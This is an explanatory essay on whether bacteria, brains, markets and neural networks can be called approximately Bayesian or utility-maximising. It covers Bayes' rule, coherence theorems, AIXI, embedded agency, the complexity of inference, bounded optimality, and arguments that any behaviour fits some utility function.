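# Can physical systems be approximately Bayesian or approximately utility-maximising?

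## Bayesian updating, utility maximisation and agents made of matter

Bayesian updating and expected utility maximisation are the standard mathematical accounts of rational belief and rational choice. Bayesian updating is a rule for revising degrees of belief in response to evidence, and expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing an action given those beliefs and some preferences. Both describe an idealised reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power. Biologists, economists, psychologists and computer scientists still apply these terms to bacteria, markets, brains and artificial neural networks, usually adding that these systems only "approximate" the ideal. People disagree about whether that qualification means anything definite.

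### Bayes' rule

Some of the core ideas go back to a paper by Thomas Bayes of 1763, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. When evidence e arrives, the Bayesian replaces the prior with a posterior probability:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\, P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h is true, and P(e) is its probability averaged across the hypotheses.

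In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes an *E. coli* bacterium in a pool of water with a sugar cube in it. The bacterium tries to swim up the sugar gradient, but at its size each measurement of the gradient is extremely noisy, so it has to track the signal over time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cell is equally likely to be heading up or down the gradient, and its sensor registers "more sugar" 60% of the time on the way up and 40% of the time on the way down. After one "more" reading, the probability of "up" is (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6. After five in a row it is about 0.88, provided that the direction stays the same and the readings are independent.

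In this toy problem, each "more" reading multiplies the odds of "up" by 1.5 and each "less" reading divides them by 1.5, so the posterior depends only on the number of "more" readings minus the number of "less" readings. A cell that kept a running tally of this difference would hold all the information a Bayesian needs from the readings, even if Bayes' rule were not explicitly represented anywhere inside it. Whether such a tally counts as Bayesian reasoning is a simple version of the later dispute.

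### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given the act:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it means getting wet if it rains (worth 0) and walking dry and free if it doesn't (worth 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so under the theory, the agent should take the umbrella.

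Changing the utilities to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free reverses the recommendation, because taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the recommendation also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Only a change of zero point or unit always preserves it. Inferring a bacterium's utility function therefore requires much more information than how it ranks outcomes.

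Expected utility theory is primarily an account of how one ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) describes it as the prevailing one, though risk aversion and goods that resist comparison are among the standing challenges to it. The theory also makes wrong predictions about many real-life choices. These errors don't refute it as an ideal, but any claim that people approximately maximise expected utility has to account for them.

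### Dutch books and coherence theorems

One old argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with two bets. Someone is 51% confident in a statement S and also 51% confident in its negation, so they will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.02 to get $1.

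In general, if someone's betting odds violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. This is the Dutch book theorem. Roughly, the converse is that odds that obey the axioms are safe from any such set of bets, given some restrictions on the bets allowed. *Dutch Book Arguments*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on the subject, credits the converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when they are safe in this sense.

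The argument extends to changes of belief over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes three wagers that together cost the bettor two cents in every possible case. The bettor cannot place the third wager at the same time as the other two. Arguments of this kind support updating by Bayes' rule in particular, but Dmitri Gallow points out, in a 2019 abstract listed on PhilArchive, that the underlying theorems hold only under non-trivial assumptions about which evidence might be received.

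An agent can also be open to a sure loss without ever suffering one. An incoherent bettor can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the mistake. A bacterium never meets a bookmaker, so to apply the argument there, one would have to find another way that incoherence could harm the cell (wasted energy is the obvious candidate) and show that it does.

A coherence theorem shows that if a system meets certain consistency or no-exploitation conditions, it can be described by probabilities, utilities or both. The theorems differ in their assumptions. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries with stated probabilities and derived only the utilities. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, but he needed implausibly strong assumptions about which acts are available.

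A representation theorem shows only that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers have objected that being representable by a probability and utility function is different from having one. The same agent can also be represented as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and failing to maximise expected utility, and the theorem can't establish which representation is right.

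### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Most of this theory places the agent outside the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to show what this makes easier. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. She can also reason about herself and alter herself, which brings its own hazards.

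Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". The common alternative is "Cartesian", and the *Embedded Agency* topic page on the online forum LessWrong uses both words. Emmy, by contrast, is an embedded agent.

The most complete theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed. AIXI interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r, and it chooses its action at step k by this formula, where m is the last step:

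$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the environment, and U is a universal machine that runs it. The last sum keeps only the programs that, given the agent's actions, produce exactly the specified observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. These weights act as the Bayesian prior, and AIXI updates by dropping programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen. The rest of the formula maximises expected utility, with total reward as the utility. It alternates between averaging over what AIXI might observe and choosing the best action, out to step m.

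No computer could run AIXI, however fast. The calculation requires determining, for every program, whether it ever produces the required output, and no algorithm can do that in general. AIXI is therefore uncomputable. It considers every computable environment but no others, so it has more computational power than anything it reasons about and cannot consider a world that contains AIXI.

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the reasoner's hypotheses, with a prior above zero. Emmy cannot rely on it, because she is too small to store even one fully detailed model of her surroundings. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes one guarantee that a Bayesian keeps without it. If a hypothesis starts with a prior of 1/1024, for example, the probability the Bayesian gives to the whole sequence of observations is always at least 1/1024 of the probability that hypothesis gives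 it. Other guarantees are lost, so the posterior can oscillate forever and estimates of unobserved quantities can be badly wrong. Some researchers, including Vanessa Kosoy, have tried to rebuild the theory without realizability. Kosoy explained her approach, "infra-Bayesianism", in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

MIRI grants that AIXI is informative about a system that roughly does Bayesian updating over a roughly good enough set of hypotheses. But it adds that embedded agents face further problems, different in kind from the one AIXI solves. For example, a Bayesian knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no physical reasoner does. If MIRI is right, a small system inside a large world might be doing well at something that doesn't approximate what AIXI does.

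The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a much less demanding way to apply talk of beliefs and goals to physical things. To predict what a thing will do, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. People who play against a chess program do this all the time. They expect it to capture an undefended queen, even though they haven't read its code. On Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs if this strategy makes many reliable predictions about its behaviour, and no further internal feature is required.

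### The dispute

In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* (2019), Wentworth imagines a complete physical model of an *E. coli* cell that correctly predicts every experiment. Biologists describe such a cell as taking in information and making decisions that approximately maximise fitness in its ancestral environment. Wentworth thinks there are strong general reasons to expect that the cell's information processing "probably approximates Bayesian reasoning (for some model of the environment)", and that its decisions approximately maximise some expected utility. If so, it should be possible to recover the cell's world-model and utility function from the physics, and he asks which equations one would have to solve to do so.

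He then puts the same question about three other systems, though he does not claim quite the same thing of each:

- For financial markets, he starts from the economists' view that prices give the best public estimates of the probabilities of future events. He asks how to recover the market's implicit model of the economy, and the approximate utility functions of the individual participants.
- For the human brain, he cites the expectation among psychologists that it approximates Bayesian reasoning and utility maximisation "at least within some bounds". The task is to get from a full wiring diagram to the person's beliefs and wants.
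- For a trained network, his example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fake data while another learns to tell the fakes from real data. Here the claim is mainly about Bayesian reasoning. He regards this as the likeliest place to find a close approximation to ideal agency, because the training mimics the situation of a decision-theoretic agent.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that this use of "approximates" is so loose that it is deeply misleading. His first comparison was the "blue-minimising robot", a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander about a machine that fires a laser at any patch of its camera image that is blue enough. The robot appears to be trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but nothing in its program represents that amount, and it would keep firing at a blue hologram indefinitely. Ngo thinks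 nobody should describe it as maximising an expected utility function. His second comparison was a single neuron, whose information processing, he said, is not even approximately Bayesian reasoning. He also cited his own *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), which argues that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. Wentworth replied that this argument treats the agent as a black box, whereas in his examples one can look inside.

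The neuron is a difficult case for Wentworth's side. In a simplified picture, a neuron adds up incoming signals and fires when the sum passes a threshold, which is close to what the tally did in the sugar example. Someone who calls the tally Bayesian has to either explain why the neuron is different or accept that it is Bayesian too. If everything that adds up noisy signals counts as Bayesian, we learn very little about brains by calling them approximately Bayesian.

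But the tally also suggests that a system can update correctly or incorrectly. Its step of 1.5 suits a sensor that is correct 60% of the time. With a sensor that is correct 90% of the time, each reading should shift the odds by a factor of 9, and a cell that still used 1.5 would reach a decision far too slowly. We could measure that error, but only after specifying which hypotheses the tally is about, how a count translates into a probability, and how large an error still counts as approximately Bayesian. Wentworth's qualifications, "for some model" and "within some bounds", leave all of this open, so one question is how to make his claim precise.

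The other question, which comes from Wentworth's title, is how many of Emmy's difficulties come simply from being a physical thing inside a larger world, and how many arise only for a system that can think about itself. Demski and Garrabrant open their survey of open problems with a person who wants to design an AI system, but Wentworth holds that biologists, economists and psychologists are already stuck on the same problems. One commenter didn't see the link, and asked what extracting utility functions from physical systems had to do with embedded agency. A bacterium shares part of Emmy's predicament, because it is much smaller than its pool and made of the same sort of molecules, but it doesn't reason about itself or plan its own improvement.

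## What a claim of approximate rationality has to specify

Nobody can test the claim that a cell is "approximately Bayesian" without first knowing five things:

- the ideal, which means the prior, the model of how evidence arises and, if the system makes choices, the utility function
- the map from physical quantities, such as the amount of a protein, to the variables of the ideal
- the measure of distance between the system and the ideal
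- the range of conditions in which that distance stays small
- the rival description that the claim beats, such as a simple reflex

### Euler's method as a comparison

Numerical analysts have the same problem when they replace an equation with a step-by-step calculation. Take the equation x′ = −x, which describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. If it starts at 1, the exact solution is e^(−t). Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate the solution, moves forward in time steps of length h and treats the rate as constant during each step:

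$$x_{n+1} = x_n - h\,x_n = (1-h)\,x_n$$

With h = 0.5, each step halves the value, giving 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The values decay towards zero as they should, but a bit too fast: at t = 1 the result is 0.25, while the exact answer is 0.37. With h = 2.5, each step multiplies the value by −1.5, giving 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and so on. The values alternate in sign and grow without limit, as they do for any step size above 2.

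Both calculations use the same method on the same equation, so you can't tell from the claim that Euler's method "approximates the equation" whether the output will decay or explode. A more useful claim is that with h = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the method stays within 0.02 of the exact solution. This is true, but it would be false with h = 0.5.

### The five parts in the sugar problem

The imaginary cell from the sugar example kept a tally of "more" readings minus "less" readings, using a sensor that is right 60% of the time. Suppose the cell stores this tally in a molecule and cannot count beyond 5 in either direction. Is it still approximately Bayesian?

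The ideal here is a Bayesian who starts at 50% for "up" and assumes that the readings are independent and the direction never changes. The map converts a tally of n to odds of 1.5ⁿ to 1 in favour of "up". The cell then matches the ideal until it gets a reading that would push the tally past its cap. After that, its error can be large. If twenty "more" readings are followed by fifteen "less" readings, the Bayesian has a net count of +5 and gives "up" a probability of 0.88. The cell's tally stops at +5 and then falls to −5, which the map converts to 0.12. Such a sequence is very rare if the direction is fixed, so the cell does much better on a measure that averages over likely sequences than on a worst-case measure.

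But real *E. coli* change direction every so often. A Bayesian who expects fairly frequent changes also stops gaining confidence at some point, because the old readings may be about an earlier heading. After those fifteen "less" readings, such a Bayesian would favour "down" too. Whether the cap looks like a defect or a sensible feature therefore depends on the model.

The claim also has to specify the prior. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group (2021) discusses experiments by Wenzel and colleagues on Bayesian neural networks, which hold a probability distribution over their connection strengths instead of a single value for each. With the usual prior, the exact posterior predicted worse than deliberately sharpened versions. The experiments suggest that the prior is part of the cause. If so, a system can predict well while quite far from the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for a standard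 prior, and moving it closer could make its predictions worse.

A claim about utilities also has to specify whose they are. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) lists several possible sources, including a task set by an experimenter, evolutionary fitness, pleasure, and preferences revealed by choices. The utilities may belong to the theorist rather than the agent. For example, Wentworth describes a bacterium as approximately maximising fitness in its ancestral environment, which can be true even if the bacterium doesn't represent fitness anywhere.

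The word "approximate" has several technical meanings. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (2015), Kwisthout defines four for the problem of finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. An approximate answer might be nearly as probable as the best one, agree with it on nearly every variable, rank among the top few, or have a good chance of being the best. An answer can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a patient has both flu and anaemia with probability 0.34, neither with probability 0.33, flu alone with probability 0.17 and anaemia alone with probability 0.16. "Neither" is almost as probable as the best answer, "both", but disagrees with it about both illnesses. "Flu alone" agrees with the best answer about flu but is only half as probable.

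In the sugar problem, the rival description could be a reflex, where the cell ignores its history and follows the latest reading. Such a cell would be right 60% of the time, while one that followed the majority of five readings would be right about 68% of the time, so a careful experiment could tell them apart. If the sensor were right 99% of the time, both cells would nearly always choose correctly, and their success wouldn't favour the Bayesian description over the reflex.

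### Behaviour claims and mechanism claims

A behaviour claim is that, given the same evidence, the system does roughly what the ideal reasoner would do. A mechanism claim is that the system's internal states and steps also correspond to the ideal reasoner's beliefs and steps.

Suppose that the cell turns around whenever its tally reaches −3. A Bayesian who thinks the sensor is right 60% of the time, and who turns when the probability of "up" falls to 0.23, would do exactly the same. So would a Bayesian who thinks the sensor is right 90% of the time and turns when the probability falls to about 0.001. The turning behaviour fits both, although they hold very different beliefs. To support a mechanism claim, a biologist would have to find the tally inside the cell, alter it directly, and check whether the cell then acts as if its belief had changed.

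In computer science, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) draws a similar distinction between the agent function, which maps everything the agent has perceived to what it does next, and the agent program, which the machine runs. Behaviour claims are about the function, and mechanism claims are about the program.

Wentworth needs a mechanism claim because he wants to recover the cell's world-model from its physics. If only the behaviour claim is true, the cell may not contain a world-model.

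### Approximating an ideal that no machine can run

AIXI is uncomputable, and the usual response is that real systems approximate it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (2018), argues that this response doesn't explain anything. The piece began as a comment on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. Its argument has five steps:

1. Let S be the set of strategies that a real agent could carry out. For Solomonoff induction, which is the predictive half of AIXI, S contains every computable strategy.
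2. The theorist defines the ideal, R, as a rule that searches all of S for the strategy with the best record so far and then follows it. (A softer version averages the strategies, weighted by performance.) R competes with the best strategy in S simply because it has access to that strategy.
3. R itself is usually not in S. Solomonoff induction searches the computable strategies but is not computable.
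4. Anything that someone can actually build is a single member of S. If averaging over several models is a good idea, then any averaging that a machine can do already happens inside that one strategy. All that R adds is the search across the whole of S, which the machine doesn't do.
5. A good machine will therefore behave much like R, but only because R copies good strategies. Its closeness to R can't explain why it works.

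nostalgebraist compares this to the idea that a strong chess player "approximates" the rule of consulting every possible chess player and weighting their moves by past success. The player's moves would resemble the rule's, but the player is not consulting anyone.

Solomonoff induction sets each program's prior weight by its length, then adjusts that weight according to how well the program predicts the data. One commenter's objection that it weights programs by length and not by performance is therefore only half true.

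A stronger reply came from chess programming. Minimax is a rule for perfect play that assumes both sides choose their best moves and works backwards from every possible end of the game. According to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, Claude Shannon published it in 1950 as the way to play chess with unlimited computing power. No computer can finish the calculation, but a program can play decent chess by looking a few moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions with a rough rule such as counting pieces, and working backwards from those scores. The designers of such programs arrived at this method by simplifying minimax, which suggests that the ideal was useful.

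nostalgebraist's rejoinder was that many different procedures have the same limit, and some are far better than others when cut short. The number π is an example. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … and the series 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + … both converge to π. After five terms, one gives 3.340 and the other gives 3.140. Both are truncations of a series for π, so that fact can't explain why one of them is about a hundred times more accurate.

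The same goes for chess. A program could follow each of its possible moves to the end of the game but consider only the alphabetically first legal move at every later turn. This is also a cut-down minimax, and it would play terribly. The ordinary program does better because piece counts a few moves ahead are a decent guide to who will win, a fact about chess that isn't part of the definition of minimax.

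The rejoinder seems right about explanation, but an ideal can still help people design things. One commenter gave the example of working out how a depth camera is moving. The exact solution takes a lot of computation, so programmers assume that two successive scans differ mainly by simple geometric transformations, which allows a much faster method. When the method fails, they know which assumption to check. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also describes an approximation of his theory in which a single agent learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and poker from scratch. If nostalgebraist is right, the agent succeeded because of the particular algorithm and those games.

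Whether a computation can approximate AIXI also depends on the measure of distance. No computation is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's exact actions, however long it runs, but for any chosen margin, some computation settles on actions whose expected reward is within that margin of the best.

The argument is much weaker against modest ideals. In the sugar problem, a cell could carry out the Bayesian calculation itself, so the ideal is a strategy that a real agent can run. If the cell's tally goes through the same steps, the reason Bayes' rule works there is also the reason the tally works.

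### The computational cost of Bayesian inference

Most of what brains have to infer lies between the sugar problem and AIXI. Researchers often describe such problems with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each setting of the variables pointing to it. The obvious way to find a posterior is to add up the probabilities of every combination of values, but 100 yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations.

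Cleverer methods exist, but none can be fast on every network unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Dagum and Luby proved the same for approximate inference in 1993, as CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* records. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, many of which people have tried and failed to solve quickly for decades. Dagum and Luby's result covers approximation to within a fixed error. (The error has to be less than one half, since anyone can achieve one half by always answering 0.5.)

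Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximation alone does not make Bayesian inference tractable. This is a difficulty for the view that the mind approximates Bayesian inference because exact inference is too hard. Their main example is the search for the most probable explanation, which many models of vision, language and social reasoning use. Finding that explanation is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. Even finding an explanation whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold is NP-hard, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

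Psychologists often find that approximate algorithms for their models are quick and accurate. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the model covers a much wider range of inputs than the algorithm can handle, and that the algorithm does well only on inputs for which the problem was already tractable.

A common suggestion is that a brain might sample, producing guesses in proportion to their posterior probability without calculating the probabilities. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample but hard to calculate. Sampling could therefore help in some cases, but not in all, because anyone who could quickly sample from every posterior could estimate the probabilities by counting samples.

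Restrictions on the network can make inference tractable again, and the best-known is bounded tree-width. Roughly, tree-width measures how far a network is from being a simple branching tree, and so how many variables an algorithm has to consider together. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, describes exact inference as tractable when both the tree-width and the number of values each variable can take are bounded. For 100 yes-or-no variables and a tree-width of 3, the standard method needs only about 100 tables of 16 entries each, instead of 10³⁰ combinations. This saving comes from restricting the network, and the answer is still exact. It is less clear which restrictions make approximation tractable when exact inference is not.

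NP-hardness is about the worst case, which a brain may never meet, so none of this shows that brains aren't Bayesian. Kwisthout and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't arguing against Bayesian models. But someone who claims that a brain approximates Bayesian inference has to say which networks it deals with and give some reason to think that those networks have a tractable structure.

### Bounded optimality

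Another option is to change the ideal so that a real machine can meet it. Russell and Subramanian start from the standard definition of a perfectly rational agent, whose agent function is

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of an agent in them. The maximum is over every possible function from perceptions to actions, including those that no machine could compute in time. A chess computer can run a program that finds the perfect move, but it will lose on time long before the program finishes. Russell and Subramanian therefore take the maximum over programs:

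$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

M is a particular machine and 𝓛_M is the set of programs it can run. A program that achieves this maximum is bounded-optimal. At least one such program always exists because 𝓛_M is finite.

In their small example, a machine has three decision rules. Rule A takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule B takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. The machine can run several rules one after another, and at the deadline it uses the best answer it has. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running C alone is worth only 0.21 on average, because C often doesn't finish in time. Running A and then B is worth 0.25, and no other program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the best program is C alone, which is worth about 0.46, compared with about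 0.38 for A and then B. So the optimal program depends on the hardware and the deadlines as well as on the quality of the rules.

This avoids nostalgebraist's objection, because the ideal is now one of the programs the machine can run. A program is then "approximately optimal" if its expected utility is close to the highest this machine could achieve. Psychologists who study "resource-rational" thinking use a related standard.

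But bounded optimality gives up a single standard of rationality for all agents, since each combination of machine, environment and utility function has its own. Eric Horvitz, an early user of the term, also defines it in *Bounded optimality* relative to the hardware and the mix of challenges in the environment. Russell and Subramanian try to recover some generality with a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if it does at least as well as any rival on sufficiently complex problems when its machine is faster than the rival's by some fixed factor.

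The best program is also usually very hard to find. Russell and Subramanian could prove optimality only for very simple agents, and they could not say which chess program is best for a PC with 8 megabytes of memory.

Bounded optimality has no necessary connection to beliefs, which is perhaps the biggest loss for Wentworth's purposes. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to contain probabilities, a world-model or a utility function. The best program for a very small cell might be a reflex. Showing that a bacterium is close to bounded-optimal therefore wouldn't show that it is Bayesian in any sense.

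The maximum is also calculated from outside the agent, by someone who compares all the programs and knows the distribution of environments. MIRI makes this complaint about a similar proposal by Laurent Orseau, in which a superintelligent designer chooses an agent to place in the world. Embedded agents can't step outside the universe to work out how they should think. This matters for a theory that an agent could use to guide itself, but much less for a biologist assessing a bacterium from outside.

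### Whether there is a general ideal to approximate

Richard Ngo has a more basic doubt about whether intelligence has a simple general theory. He uses "realism about rationality" to mean the view that reasoning and intelligence are like momentum, which physicists can define with a precise equation. He thinks they are more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings.

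Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that he too thinks rationality is closer to fitness, and that this doesn't make it less worth studying. Fitness is messy, but biologists have built substantial theories on it, such as kin selection. Demski thinks we may be able to find something like the theory of evolution for agents.

Ngo later decided that he had put the point badly. He now thinks the disagreement is about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can teach us about less extreme systems. One animal can be fitter than another even if "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and he suspects that the same is true of rationality. Demski partly agreed, but argued that some of the theory is about limited reasoners. His example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they have been proved or refuted. It describes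 how a reasoner improves over time, though Demski admitted that it still needs a massive amount of computing power. He described the approach as starting with idealised rationality and trying to make it more realistic. Ngo doubts that this will make much progress if the starting point is incoherent.

Another commenter pointed out that algorithms don't necessarily get simpler as they get better. The fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are much more complicated than the one taught in schools. Similarly, the best program for a given brain or cell might have no short description. Someone replied that a simple theory could still describe how performance depends on the available resources, even if the best programs are complicated.

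Ngo's doubt matters little for the sugar problem, where the hypotheses and the sensor are fully specified and Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. It is much more serious for a claim about a whole brain, because nobody has written down the prior, model and utility function that a person is supposed to approximate. If Ngo is right, there may be no natural way to choose them.

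## Why any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility

An observer can always work backwards from what a brain or a bacterium does to a utility function that fits, because every behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function. The claim that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore excludes no behaviour. People often support the claim with a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, but applying the theorem requires much more information than an observer of behaviour has.

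### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery, in this theory, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as an apple with probability 0.7 and a cherry with probability 0.3. The theorem is about an agent that has preferences between lotteries. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists its four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- **Completeness:** the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X (or both, in which case it is indifferent).
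- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any probability p between 0 and 1. (The first of these mixtures gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.)
- **Continuity:** if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

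An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To find U for an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, we can set U(apple) = 1 and U(cherry) = 0. We then offer the agent a choice between a certain banana and a gamble between an apple and a cherry, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. If it is indifferent when the apple has probability 0.7, then U(banana) = 0.7. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks of the theorem as a way to compress a description. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, but if the axioms hold, ten numbers are enough to predict the agent's choice between any two lotteries.

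The theorem takes the outcomes, the probabilities and the preferences as given. Richard Ngo points out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that the preferences are hypothetical and all belong to a single moment. You can ask a person what they would choose between many pairs of lotteries, but a biologist watching a bacterium sees only one stream of movements, with no outcomes or probabilities specified.

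### Shah's construction

Shah used this gap against an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Let a history h be everything that has happened so far, and let π(h) be the action that a system takes after that history. Then define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U. A simpler utility function assigns 1 to the whole history that actually occurs and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others.

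Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Suppose it twitches left, right, right. There are eight possible sequences of three twitches, and if we give this one a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, the robot has maximised utility. If it had twitched right, left, left, we would have given the 1 to that sequence. The utility function only records what the robot did, so it doesn't help us predict the fourth twitch. We can describe a rock the same way, by giving the highest utility to lying still, or to rolling if someone kicks it.

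Shah accepts that the theorem is true, but argues that one can't infer that a system has goals just because its behaviour can be described as maximising utility. He does expect goal-directed behaviour from most systems that contain an explicit utility function, because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down inside a machine.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's construction and extends it to every object in the universe. It then suggests testing instead whether modelling an object as a maximiser is a good idea for the modeller. If it is, the object's behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to them. This test is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and the rock fails it because describing what the rock wants adds nothing to the physics.

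### The blue-minimising robot

The robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough to its camera. It is a harder case than the rock because it seems to have an obvious goal. But it keeps shooting at a blue hologram and ignores the grey projector that produces it. A machine with the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector. When Alexander fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, the robot neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, and starts shooting at yellow things.

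One could make the utility function fit the robot's behaviour by changing it to "minimise whatever the current visual system registers as blue, except for holograms". Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding bends until it passes through every data point but no longer predicts new ones. The robot's builders may have had the goal of removing blue things, but he calls the robot itself "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

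The hologram example shows that a specific claim about utility can be wrong. If the robot minimised the amount of blue in the world, we could predict what it would do about the projector, and that prediction fails. No test could refute the vaguer claim that the robot maximises some utility.

In the comments, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves identically but does plan. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, assigns negative utility to blue ones, and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour. No behavioural experiment could distinguish the two robots, but Wei Dai's has a mechanism that uses utility and Alexander's does not. It still isn't obvious what Wei Dai's robot wants, because the real world is not a grid of coloured cells.

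### Ngo's two definitions of coherent behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at one moment, but Yudkowsky's argument is about what agents do over time. Ngo therefore looked for a definition of coherence that applies to observed behaviour. His test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller ends up back at the start with $150 less, which looks like a standard example of incoherence.

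One definition treats whole histories of the universe as the outcomes. The traveller might then prefer histories that contain a round trip. Shah's construction gives a matching utility function for any set of choices, so no choices are incoherent under this definition.

The other definition treats momentary states of the world as the outcomes. Each state has a fixed value, and its total utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Suppose the traveller could have stayed put each time, but paid to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Each city must then have a higher total utility than the one before it. San Francisco would have to be better than itself, so no utility function over states fits this behaviour.

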